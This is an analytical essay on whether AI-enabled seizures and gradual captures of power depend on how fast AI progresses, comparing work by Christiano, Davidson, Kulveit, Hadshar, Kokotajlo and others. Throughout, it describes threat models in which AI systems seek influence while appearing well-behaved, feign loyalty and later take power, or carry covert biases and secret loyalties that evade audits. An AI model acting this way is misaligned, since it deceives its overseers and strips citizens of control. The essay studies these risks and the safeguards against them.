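
Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* gave an early account of such a decline. Its first half is about the difference between what people want and what they can measure. AI is easiest to train on goals with a clear score, so it may become very good at reducing reported crimes without preventing as many actual ones, or at increasing people's wealth on paper without giving them more control over anything. Most indicators would improve, and for a while people really would be better off. Sensible observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong, and any country that stopped to find out would fall behind.

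The essay's second half describes a more abrupt failure. Some AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that served their interests. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then cause many of them to fail at once, and people might be unable to regain control. In both halves, people could lose control without any human group gaining it. But a group that chose the scores could exploit the problem in the first half, for instance by having every ministry report on "public satisfaction" but not on whether the public can change anything.

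In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls these two patterns decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive risk comes from a single overwhelming event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of trust and rights. These harms interact and weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. A regulator who assessed each harm separately might find each one tolerable.

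Kasirzadeh's distinction resembles the one between seizure and capture, but it concerns how a catastrophe happens, not who has power afterwards. An accumulative catastrophe could leave everyone powerless. A successful capture might involve no collapse, and the Apex executives, for example, would much prefer a country that functions well. Her conceptual argument and invented scenario show how small harms could add up to a disaster but give little idea of how likely that is.

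### Concentrated power without full automation

All of these accounts except Kasirzadeh's rely heavily on the assumption that AI will be able to do most of what people do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor assume less. They think AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They also expect that people will remain in control of AI and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising it.

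Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless regard concentration of power as a serious risk, along with inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the weakening of democracy. They think these harms come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests, and that AI amplifies problems capitalist societies already have. Their main precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought dangerous factories and great inequality but also gave rise to socialism. They note that these harms resemble Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, although they put less weight on attackers and doubt that the result would be an existential catastrophe.

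The modest assumption makes Kulveit and colleagues' concern easier to accept, but it also supports a less alarming conclusion. A company can use AI to dominate its market and pressure politicians while still employing 50,000 people, who can vote, join a union or leave for a competitor. Countries have sometimes undone this familiar kind of capture. The permanent loss of power they fear would happen only if the company, and nearly every other potential employer, stopped needing those people.

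Narayanan and Kapoor are also wary of keeping the most powerful AI systems in a few trusted hands, a popular remedy for other AI risks. Strict licensing might make it harder for terrorists to get advanced AI, but it would leave a handful of companies in control of it, and everyone else would depend on those companies not to fail or abuse their position. Drago and Laine reach much the same view from far more dramatic premises. They want to spread AI widely, but first to strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks so that governments have less reason to centralise it.

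## The view that seizure and capture are both possible at any speed

Some researchers worry about both coups and gradual capture. They think the pace of AI progress affects which routes to power are open, but that routes of both kinds exist whether AI takes one year or twenty to go from human-level ability to far beyond it.

Rose Hadshar took a version of this position in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suspected that the whole worry about concentrated power depended on very fast progress. Qureshi said progress might be slower because of permits and red tape, or because AI systems need so much computing power to run that companies can afford fewer copies, which would weaken the feedback loop in AI research. Hadshar replied that only some routes to power need a big intelligence explosion.

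### Which routes need an intelligence explosion

Hadshar thinks a company could secretly build a robot army only if AI progress were fast, because it would have to become far more powerful than everyone else very quickly and without anyone noticing.

A head of state who makes the army's AI systems personally loyal to him doesn't need an intelligence explosion or a supplier with better AI than its competitors. In Hadshar's account, the failures that allow this are political. The government is already becoming less democratic, and the AI companies fail to agree among themselves to stop him. Competition between companies makes a coup by any one of them harder, but it could help him, since he can buy from another company if one refuses.

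Slow adoption by the army would not necessarily prevent this. Hadshar thinks how carefully an army checks its AI systems matters more than how quickly it installs them. Rushing makes checking harder, but so does relying on a supplier that is far ahead, because only that supplier's own AI may be good enough to test its products. An army that relies on such a supplier could spend ten years on the purchase and still fail to check the systems properly.

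Most of the economic routes come late, possibly after a long and gradual period of automation. For example, governments would lose their financial reason to look after voters only after they drew most of their revenue from AI. But one route depends on a large intelligence explosion. A country or company might grow so much faster than everyone else that it eventually produced 99% of the world's output, which Hadshar's colleague Tom Davidson calls "outgrowing the world".

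Hadshar also worries that people will stop understanding what is happening, and she thinks this may matter more if AI progress is slower. Gaining power by confusing the public takes time. A company with better AI might understand events better than its rivals, use that understanding to make money, and spend the money on still better AI, but each round takes a while. Meanwhile, other people may be distracted by unemployment, the threat of war or an argument about whether AI systems deserve rights. Even a well-connected businessman might not distinguish ordinary backroom deals from ones that will permanently end his influence.

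The evidence for this is thin, as Hadshar partly admits. Qureshi cited research, co-authored by Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources and are harder to mislead than one might think. Hadshar doesn't expect that to last once people rely on AI to decide what deserves their attention, but she accepts that AI could also make fact-checking much better. Confusion could also arise in faster worlds. The 80,000 Hours profile lists the speed of AI progress as a possible cause, since events might move too quickly for anyone without the best AI to follow.

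Hadshar would expect institutions to respond in time if the world kept changing at its ordinary pace. She finds that implausible, and thinks technology will move much faster than today, even if not a hundred times faster. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the similar point that in a slow takeoff, AI would already have changed the economy and society a great deal before it surpassed people. The post considers a slow takeoff more likely to end well overall, but not clearly safer in every respect. Governments would have more years to act, but they might spend them dealing with mass unemployment.

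### Could one project dominate in a slower takeoff?

A head of state can stage a coup without being ahead of other countries in AI. World domination requires a lead, and many people expect that nobody would get a large enough one in a slow takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a slow takeoff would probably leave many actors with advanced AI, because developers would license copies to customers and competitors would have time to catch up. They thought this would probably preserve something close to the existing balance of power in the short term.

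Kokotajlo argued against this kind of view in his 2019 post on soft takeoff. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run ten to a hundred times as fast, a forecast he took from Paul Christiano. That is slow only by comparison with a takeoff lasting days. His argument has four steps:

1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier.
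2. If progress is ten to a hundred times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months should confer the same advantage.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.
4. The leading project could keep its lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

He concluded that there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over the world if it chose to. He mainly worried that the project's AI would take over for itself, and did not expect a human group to try. But the argument would apply just as well to people who controlled the AI.

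For the historical claim, Kokotajlo used the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about nine games in ten. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. One commenter objected that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because the world of 1910 didn't produce enough. The commenter also pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States had roughly a thirty-year lead in weapons and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo conceded that he might be wrong about the tanks and wasn't sure what to conclude from Afghanistan. The Afghan case suggests that a lead large enough to defeat an army may be too small to govern a country, let alone the world.

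The claim about hoarding was the most controversial. Kokotajlo pointed out that a leading project doesn't have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everything others publish as well as its own secrets. He doubted that spying would speed up as much as research, since spies and employees would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also thought rich investors would support a project that sold nothing, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind through years of losses.

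Christiano replied, much as he had argued against Bostrom, that a project that hoarded its inventions would fall behind competitors who sold theirs and spent the money on chips and one another's technology. Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that a company could avoid this by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine.

Another commenter objected that the thirty-year figure comes from great powers, which already had a large share of the world's resources. An AI project that spends $1 billion a year has about a hundred-thousandth of world output, so it would have to double about seventeen times to match the world economy. Even a project spending $100 billion a year would have to double about ten times. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had less than a hundred-thousandth of Mexico's income when he landed there, but ruled it three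 years later.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the fourth step that he thought none of these objections had caught. He had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose every project makes one important discovery a month, and the leader is 36 discoveries, or three years, ahead. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, the same 36 discoveries amount to a lead of less than four months. By his own estimate, the leader at that pace needs a three-year lead to dominate the world, or 360 discoveries.

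He compared projects that share no discoveries to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second still passes each point three seconds after the first. If most discoveries are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars forward, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would therefore be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

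The correction badly weakens the argument but doesn't quite refute its conclusion. One reader asked whether the number of secret discoveries might matter more than the number of months, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. Thirty-six secrets could include a decisive weapon, though a project could hardly count on that. He also thought a company that did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still gain a decisive advantage.

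Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily. Kokotajlo then explained that he had imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps "some skullduggery", never by fighting it. Usually, he imagined this happening after AI systems had taken over the company. If people still ran the company, this would be capture, and it would give them a great power's resources without the seventeen doublings.

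### Capture during an intelligence explosion

The Apex AI story in the 80,000 Hours profile describes this kind of capture in a world where AI progress is very fast. The intelligence explosion frightens the government into putting all American AI development under one council, and it gives Apex a slight lead just as the council is choosing its members and suppliers. From then on, Apex gains power mainly because everyone else depends on its products.

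By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the most important decisions about military AI, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. Its AI systems all run on Apex's technology and are covertly biased towards the company. Less advanced models can't detect the bias, and hardly anyone outside the council and the big AI companies has access to better ones. Most citizens' personal AI advisers are weaker versions of models made by Apex or its rival, Paradox. When citizens ask about the proposed merger of the two companies, the advisers argue that it serves the national interest.

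The executives would gain little by seizing the council in 2035, and doing so would show everyone who was in charge. They are safer leaving the president in office and letting the council keep meeting.

Voters have no say in the creation of the council because elections are infrequent and it is created between them. But the United States would hold federal elections in 2030, 2032 and 2034, and an opposition party with an independent source of information could have campaigned to abolish the council in each. In the story, the council survives these elections only because voters get nearly all their information through systems that Apex and Paradox control.

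The story also shows that economic growth may reveal little about power. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries' economies have stagnated. If the United States produced a quarter of world output in 2029, the world economy has grown by only about half. Christiano's test, which looks for a doubling of world output, would not yet have detected any kind of takeoff six years after the intelligence explosion began.

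### One route for each combination

Seizure and capture each have at least one worked example under both fast and slow takeoffs, if a fast takeoff goes from human-level AI research to far beyond it in about a year and a slow one takes more than ten. Davidson and colleagues describe the secret drone army, and the other three examples come from 80,000 Hours.

| | Seizure | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast: about a year** | A company turns its factories over to making tiny drones, which attack senior officials and then patrol the capital. **Needs:** a large intelligence explosion; a near-monopoly on the best AI; factories that run without people; a government that notices too late. | Apex makes itself indispensable to the council that runs American AI. **Needs:** an early lead; a government that centralises AI development; officials who can't work without the company's systems; no outsider able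 to detect their bias. |
| **Slow: more than ten years** | A head of state gets the army to buy AI systems that obey him personally, then cancels an election. **Needs:** autonomous weapons in part of the army; weak courts and legislature; AI companies that don't jointly refuse. No company has to be ahead. | Elections continue, but AI systems run by large companies help choose the candidates and a few oligarchs settle policy. **Needs:** AI that does nearly all jobs; parties and voters who rely on a few companies' systems; payments generous enough to keep voters content. |

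The slow coup requires the least from technology. The army needs some machines that can fight without soldiers, but nobody has to automate the economy or pull ahead of competitors. Slow capture of the kind in the table requires AI to eventually replace nearly all workers. So someone who expects AI to improve gradually and never replace most workers has more reason to fear the coup than this kind of capture, even though gradual progress is usually associated with capture.

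However, the slow coup requires a good deal of political failure. According to 80,000 Hours, coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and democracies seldom slide all the way into dictatorship. A president who wanted personally loyal robots would normally face judges, generals and legislators who could block him, and over ten years he would have to overcome quite a few of them.

All four examples are invented, so they show that the combinations are conceivable but not how likely they are. People who accept all four can still disagree about which deserves the most attention. Hadshar says that she and Davidson recognise the same dangers, but that she places more value on further work on wealth and public understanding than he does.

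### When capture prepares a coup

Seizure and capture can also follow one another. Davidson and colleagues describe backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on his power. In extreme cases this ends in an executive coup, where he abolishes whatever checks remain. They count more than 200 successful conventional coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have become rarer in recent decades, while concern about backsliding has grown.

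AI could help a leader with each stage of backsliding. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. A tax office that can audit only a few people could use cheap AI to audit every donor to the opposition. AI could also replace officials who might refuse an improper order or report it to a journalist. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about bodies that exist to restrain the government, such as electoral commissions. Job losses and bitter new political disputes could make all this easier, since such upheaval tends to increase the risk of both coups and backsliding.

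In one fictional example, a head of state centralises AI development, citing national security, and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslide victories with the help of AI that tailors messages to voters. He monitors the population, prosecutes selected opponents and stages a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, which investigators blame on a foreign power. He uses the attack to justify emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature without serious opposition.

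Historians would probably date this coup to the day the president dissolved the legislature, although by then most of the people who could have stopped him had lost their power. 80,000 Hours notes that the line between backsliding and an executive coup is blurry and political. The president's supporters could defend each earlier step as the lawful act of an elected government.

This route takes time because landslide victories depend on the electoral calendar. If AI went from human-level research to far beyond it within a year, a leader who wanted to win several elections first might lose his technological advantage before the second one, so he would do better to hack the army. A slower takeoff would leave time for more elections, which he could win or lose.

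Backsliding can also lead to a military coup. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI may help a head of state remove important checks before he asks for personal control of military AI. They describe a popular president who announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. The press protests and some officials resign, but the courts let him go ahead. If he later asks for military robots that put his directives first, the officials most likely to object will already have left.

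Hadshar suspects that many power grabs would come at the end of a long, messy process of this kind. By then the world might look so different that plans to protect today's American government would be irrelevant. The group seizing power might be an unfamiliar organisation of people and AI systems. If she is right, it may be better to intervene in the earlier stages. But if a company or president could stage a coup within the next few years, the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend would apply to institutions that still exist.

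### When a coup begins a longer capture

Seizure can also come first, because whoever seizes one institution still has to deal with the others that make important decisions. The seizure might happen inside a company. Hadshar describes AI companies replacing their staff with systems intensely loyal to a few people at the top, and internal struggles in which one faction defeats the others. From outside, this could look like an ordinary boardroom dispute. The winners could then extend their influence over many years by turning the public against their opponents, or by giving other powerful groups what they want in exchange for being left alone.

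A ruler who took over the country with the best AI might try to outgrow the rest of the world. According to 80,000 Hours, his country would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading abroad. He would also have to accept the risk that a faction at home might later use the same strategy against him. At present no country has more than a quarter of world output.

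If his country started with a quarter of world output and grew by 20% a year, roughly the rate in the Apex story, while everyone else grew by 3%, its share would reach half after about seven years and 99% after about 37. So although the coup might take only a weekend, the capture that followed would take a generation, and other countries would have most of that time to copy his technology or unite against him. Much faster growth would shorten the process, which is why Hadshar thinks this route needs a large intelligence explosion.

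A coup also affects who is in charge during the capture that follows. Hadshar suggests that people willing to seize power may be unusually likely to lack empathy or enjoy cruelty. Anton Leicht expects welfare payments to continue only for a time after workers lose their economic leverage. They would continue at first partly because the people running the system would still believe in it. A regime that began with a coup might have few such people from the start, so the payments could end sooner.

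### Safeguards when the speed is unknown

If both dangers exist at several speeds, a safeguard against one route may do little about the others. Hadshar's example is audits for secret loyalties in AI systems, which could stop a secretly loyal army from overthrowing a government but wouldn't help citizens who were slowly losing their economic leverage. The audits might even remove a check on the government, because a thorough auditor would find a secret off switch that a well-meaning AI company had built in case a president tried to use its systems to seize power.

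Hadshar is very uncertain about priorities, but she leans towards measures that would help against many routes to a power grab. She wants more transparency about what AI companies and governments are doing, and good AI tools for courts, legislatures and investigative journalists. Such tools might help a journalist uncover a plan for a coup or a company's growing hold over a ministry, whether AI had taken one year or fifteen to become powerful enough to enable either. The tools also carry risks, since software that helps citizens organise against a coup could also help the people planning one.

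## Which frameworks depend on unstated assumptions about speed

A hidden assumption is an unstated premise that an argument needs. For example, the argument that an AI company could easily deceive its auditors might need AI to be improving very fast, or it might only need the auditors to have worse AI than the company. Readers who expect slow progress need to know which, because the second can be true at any speed.

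### Changing the speed and nothing else

One way to test whether a framework depends on fast progress is to vary the speed while holding fixed the lead and how widely AI is used. Suppose a chief executive has planted secret loyalties in his company's models. The army runs on those models, and the auditors' own AI is behind by three years of progress at the recent rate. Whether AI reached this point within a year of automating its own research or took fifteen years, the auditors miss the loyalties and the army's models obey him. His coup therefore depends on a lead and on deployment, and rapid progress matters only as one way of getting them.

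The result is different for a company that secretly builds an army of drones. If the company keeps its lead and its factories but needs fifteen years instead of a few months, tax inspectors and local reporters have much longer to investigate its warehouses, and an antitrust case has time to finish. The plan probably fails even though the lead hasn't changed, so the scenario depends on speed itself. Rose Hadshar applied much the same test in her interview with 80,000 Hours, where she called a big intelligence explosion "entirely load bearing" for the robot-army scenario.

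A comparison of takeoff speeds has to hold the lead fixed in capability rather than in months. At nine times the ordinary pace, rivals close a lead of three years' ordinary progress in four months. A slow takeoff may make such a lead harder to gain, but a plotter who does gain one has much more time to use it.

An exchange under Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile* (2025), which announced her 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration, shows how useful it can be to hold the size of an AI lead constant when assessing an argument. A commenter thought she had left out the most important economic argument, Wei Dai's claim that advanced AI could make enormous organisations much more efficient. Organisations stop growing partly because people are hard to coordinate, and copies of a single AI system might not have that problem. Hadshar replied that this would concentrate power only if someone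 also had far better AI than everyone else. If many countries had similar systems, they could all discover the advantages of size, and she saw no reason why one would dominate. She concluded that the argument described one way of outgrowing the rest of the world and was not a separate route to power.

How fast AI improves is also easily confused with how fast it works. Davidson and colleagues expect that an advanced AI system could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour, given its volume and speed. Both points would still hold if AI stopped improving once it reached the necessary level. An official who had to check ten thousand AI-drafted contracts by Friday would struggle regardless of how long the system had taken to develop.

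A writer who says that institutions are too slow for AI isn't necessarily assuming a fast takeoff. Hadshar's general worry, for example, is that checks on power evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and may not work once governments and companies add vast numbers of AI workers. That worry applies to a slow takeoff too, though legislators would have more time to adopt AI themselves.

The test simplifies by treating speed as a single number. Hadshar is less worried by an army that adopts AI at a medium pace throughout than by one that adopts it slowly for years, never learns to check it properly and then suddenly rushes, even though the two might have the same average speed.

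### "Because" and "even if"

Capture is gradual, but that doesn't mean it requires gradual progress in AI, although people can easily make that mistake. The claim that people lose power even if progress is slow implies only that slow progress won't protect them. This is very different from claiming that they lose power because progress is slow, which would imply that faster progress would protect them.

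In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could permanently disempower humanity even if it advances and spreads "without necessarily any acute jumps in capabilities". They are answering people who think the danger lies in a sudden leap or a coordinated betrayal by AI systems, but their argument does not assume that no leap will happen.

Several of the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe get worse as change speeds up. Companies that employ people have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security contributions, but few comparable rules apply to AI. If regulators can't keep up, that difference gives companies another reason to replace workers. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar problem in culture, where AI could produce subtler versions of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction faster than people learn to resist them. Societies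 took decades to become wary of the existing versions.

A reader therefore can't dismiss the paper just because he expects a very fast takeoff. Someone might stage a coup before the gradual process has gone very far, but if the coup is prevented, the process could continue, and people could still lose their jobs and their leverage over the following years.

Some narrower claims do depend on how fast AI progresses. Gaining power by confusing the public is slow, the welfare cuts that Anton Leicht fears would take about a generation, and a president who dismantles democracy by winning landslides needs several elections. A takeoff lasting a single year would leave too little time for any of these.

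### What each conclusion needs

The table applies the test to six accounts. "Slower" means AI takes more than ten years to go from human-level research to far beyond it, and "faster" means about one year.

| Account | What its authors state about speed | Step that uses speed | What survives a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson and colleagues) | Progress could accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. | One project pulls far ahead; armies deploy AI in a hurry; a company builds weapons in secret. | **If slower:** coups through a flawed command structure, and through secret loyalties or hacking if someone still has a large lead. The secret build-up probably fails. |
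| *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues) | Incremental progress is enough. | No essential step. Faster change gives regulators and cultures less time to adapt. | **If faster:** people still lose their leverage, unless someone seizes power first. |
| *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine) | People could lose power gradually or suddenly. | No essential step, but speed affects how long workers can still bargain. | **At either speed:** governments and companies lose their reason to invest in people once AI does nearly all the work. |
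| *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh) | A decisive risk comes from one overwhelming event; an accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms. | Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than society repairs them. | **If faster:** accumulation, over a shorter period. **If much slower:** perhaps only a series of manageable problems. |
| *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and co-authors) | AI automates research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by about the end of the year. | The company finishes between two federal elections. | **If slower:** a small committee could still control AI, but it would have to survive several elections. |
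| *Extreme power concentration* (80,000 Hours) | An intelligence explosion could give one developer a lasting lead, but it might be weak or never happen. | One company or country gets far ahead; people have too little time to adapt. | **If slower:** a coup by a head of state, the loss of economic leverage and biased AI advisers. Outgrowing the world becomes much harder. |

*AI-Enabled Coups* is the hardest of these to classify. Davidson and colleagues say they make no strong assumptions about how many leading AI projects there are, what political system the country has, or whether people can align AI, meaning make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. They argue that developers who can align AI can align it with one person. If developers fail without noticing, AI systems that only pretend to be loyal might help someone stage a coup and later take power themselves. Only obviously misaligned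 AI would discourage plotters.

Speed is not on the list, but Davidson and colleagues openly rely on it when they explain how one project could pull far ahead and when they warn that safeguards may come too late. They don't work out how much of their argument would remain without acceleration.

Much of the argument about AI-enabled power grabs would still hold if AI progress were slow, because government centralisation or rising costs could also leave one project far ahead. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. They compare frontier AI to a natural monopoly, an industry in which one supplier tends to win because starting up is expensive and serving another customer is cheap. A monopoly of this kind could form over fifteen years as easily as over one.

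Speed does affect the size of the risk, since Davidson and colleagues think the risk is much higher with a single leading project. A reader who doubts that progress will accelerate should therefore lower their estimate, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

Their account also includes executive coups, which come at the end of democratic backsliding. In his interview on AXRP, Davidson said that mature democracies seem less robust against these than against military coups. His best historical example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades and which many observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He expects AI to first make this kind of coup more plausible. His account therefore depends on speed much less than the military coup scenario alone would suggest.

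The accounts of capture depend mostly on how much human work AI replaces, but speed also affects them. Hadshar's interviewer, Qureshi, pointed out that AI might automate office work well before manual work. Hadshar agreed that some workers could become more valuable before losing value, and that people might use the extra leverage in that period to strengthen their institutions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar sequence in a simplified economic model, where wages rise for a time as automation advances and then collapse before automation is complete.

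How much the gap between capable office software and capable robots helps workers depends on how long it lasts. If the robots arrive fifteen years after the software, electricians and nurses have time to form parties, win elections and perhaps amend a constitution. If the robots arrive after eighteen months, these workers may gain little more than a large pay rise. People could lose their economic leverage in both cases, but the claim that they would also lose their political power assumes that they had too little time to protect it or failed to use the time they had.

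Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk depends on speed in a less obvious way. If AI causes five serious problems a year and courts, newspapers and regulators fix five a year, nothing accumulates. The harms in her scenario are slow compared with a sudden catastrophe, but they must still arrive faster than institutions can repair them. Someone who expects AI to change society at the pace of electricity should therefore find her argument less worrying, even though she wrote it to describe gradual harm.

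*AI 2027* states its assumptions about speed most explicitly, since it dates events month by month. But the ending in which a small committee controls superintelligent AI also depends on a political decision by the company and the government to keep the technology in a few hands. They could make the same decision in a slower takeoff, but over ten years the committee would have to survive five federal elections, and any new Congress could question the committee's existence.

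The 80,000 Hours profile contains a clearer case of a hidden assumption, though in an argument for optimism. It suggests that one reason power might remain distributed is that the feedback from automating AI research could be weak, in which case no developer could gain and keep a large lead. This assumes that only acceleration can produce a large lead. A government could also create one by merging its country's AI companies, even without an intelligence explosion. Weak feedback is still good news, but it doesn't guarantee that power stays distributed.

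The profile also takes no firm position on when full automation will come. It cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations only by 2116. The two questions are similar, so the 69-year gap between the answers suggests that they deserve little trust. Neither date implies a particular takeoff speed, since AI could reach human level in 2047 and then take a month or thirty years to far surpass people.

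How capable AI becomes matters at least as much as how fast it improves. Davidson and colleagues state that their risk factors require AI much more advanced than today's, but people disagree about what level is dangerous. When a commenter on *New 80k problem profile* proposed banning superintelligence, Hadshar replied that less capable AI might be enough to concentrate power dangerously.

### Other reasons for emphasising different dangers

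Davidson and Hadshar disagree about how central power grabs are, although they wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Lukas Finnveden and, in the same year, a paper on types of intelligence explosion with Will MacAskill. Their disagreement is slight evidence against the idea that beliefs about speed explain which danger people emphasise. If such beliefs did explain it, people who shared a forecast would usually worry about the same thing.

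Hadshar values further work on wealth and public understanding more than Davidson does, but doesn't attribute the disagreement to different forecasts of AI progress. The two may privately expect different speeds despite having signed the same report, and the interview includes only Hadshar's side of the disagreement. Still, Hadshar's account is some evidence that a shared view of how AI might develop doesn't settle which danger comes first.

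Much of her reasoning concerns tractability, or how much difference people can make by working on a problem now. She is less inclined to focus on power grabs because she suspects they often come late. She gives a similar reason for paying less attention to the economic routes, which could unfold over such a long and messy period that nobody can easily predict or influence them now. Much more AI labour will also be available to help solve later problems, whereas only people can work on the early ones. She therefore favours work on public understanding, which could help with several dangers and may need attention soon.

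Tractability depends partly on speed, however. If AI takes twenty years to surpass people, a problem that arises at the end is a long way off, and researchers will have had capable AI assistants for much of that time. If it takes one year, the same problem could arise before a new research institute can hire its staff. Someone who changed her forecast might reasonably change her priorities too, even if she still thought the same routes were possible.

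Another possible explanation is that some researchers look for people with plans while others look for incentives. Hadshar roughly describes the main difference between work on power grabs and work on gradual disempowerment this way, and thinks nearly everyone involved would agree that both matter. The recommendations fit her description. Davidson and colleagues want to stop a particular executive or president from misusing AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues want to protect human influence across whole societies. But this doesn't explain the disagreement with Davidson very well, because Hadshar, when pressed to choose, told Qureshi that scenarios with powerful people deliberately seeking control worry her more and are probably how things will turn out.

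Academic background may also play a part. Davidson and colleagues draw on scholars of coups, who mostly study events with a date, a place and a winner. Kulveit and colleagues draw on theories of cultural evolution, which explain how beliefs spread because they help the groups that hold them. They also use Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens. In their account, South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after autocratic governments began investing in education. Someone who studies such changes will naturally ask how AI might reverse them.

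This explanation is hard to test, since people may choose their reading after deciding what worries them. Davidson's career fits the speed explanation just as well, because he worked on takeoff speeds before he turned to coups. Modelling very rapid progress might well lead a researcher to ask what one person could do with it.

People also disagree about how concentrated power has to be before it counts as a catastrophe. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar notes that some worry mainly about one person or a handful of people taking charge, while others would also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. She considers an argument that a lone dictator would be especially bad because he might be eccentric or never reflect on his values. If that is right, seizures matter most, since one person can hardly end up in charge without a seizure. Someone equally troubled by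 the rule of 5,000 executives has more reason to worry about capture. Neither position requires a forecast of AI progress.

Her post lists other disagreements in the field: whether rule by a few people is really distinct from an AI takeover, whether deliberate plots matter more than economic forces, and whether a company head or a head of state is more likely to seize power. The list does not include speed. She meant it only to give a flavour of the different views, so the omission proves little, but she would probably have included speed if it were the main disagreement among researchers.

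In April 2025, 80,000 Hours published *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile that drew largely on *AI-Enabled Coups* and described three deliberate routes to power: AI developers seizing control, military coups, and political leaders using AI to entrench themselves. In December it published *Extreme power concentration*, written by Hadshar, which placed economic forces and damage to public understanding alongside power grabs. This change in emphasis might look like a sign that the organisation now expected a more gradual takeoff.

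The contents suggest otherwise, since the main story in the December profile, that of Apex AI, begins with an intelligence explosion. Hadshar says she originally drafted a profile about AI-enabled coups, but changed it because she found she cared more about other dynamics and thought "coups" was too "spicy" a word. It might turn the subject into a partisan fight and drive away people who would otherwise join a broad coalition against concentrated power. The new title therefore reflects, in significant part, a judgement about how to talk to the public.

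Authors also focus on different parts of the subject. Hadshar considers *AI-Enabled Coups*, *Gradual Disempowerment* and the work on the intelligence curse the best writing on concentrated power so far, but she thinks each analyses only some of the possible scenarios. If a paper on coups discusses wages only briefly, that doesn't imply its authors think wages are safe.

### What it costs to leave speed unstated

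People who choose which safeguards to fund may be assuming a particular speed of AI progress without realising it. For example, audits for secret loyalties help against some seizures but hardly at all against capture. Davidson and colleagues want independent investigators to examine a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code that produced it and that code's full change history. A company would have to give investigators access to its most valuable secrets, so these audits would take a lot of persuasion, money and technical work.

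Even the most thorough audit would do little to prevent some seizures of power. If a president's robots openly obeyed him, there would be nothing hidden to find. An outsider could also hack systems that had passed the audit.

Davidson and colleagues recommend transparency about who uses which AI systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power, as a protection against coups, but it could also expose capture. If a chief executive used a tenth of his company's chips for a project that nobody else could identify, the records would give his board a reason to ask questions. Similar records might show that a finance ministry now did 90% of its analysis with one company's model, a possible sign of capture. Somebody would still have to read the records and be able to act on them.

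A simple calculation shows how a forecast about speed can affect such choices. The numbers are invented. Suppose, for simplicity, that seizure and capture are equally bad and never happen together. Suppose also that the chance of a successful seizure is 10% in a fast takeoff and 3% in a slow one, while the chance of capture is 5% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one. Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% can combine these figures as follows.

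| | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 10% | 3% | 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 3% | 5.1% |
| Capture | 5% | 10% | 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10% | 8.5% |

Capture is the larger risk on these numbers, but it becomes the smaller one if the chance of a fast takeoff rises above about 58%. Two people could therefore agree on every conditional risk and still recommend different priorities, only because one put the chance of a fast takeoff at 50% and the other at 70%.

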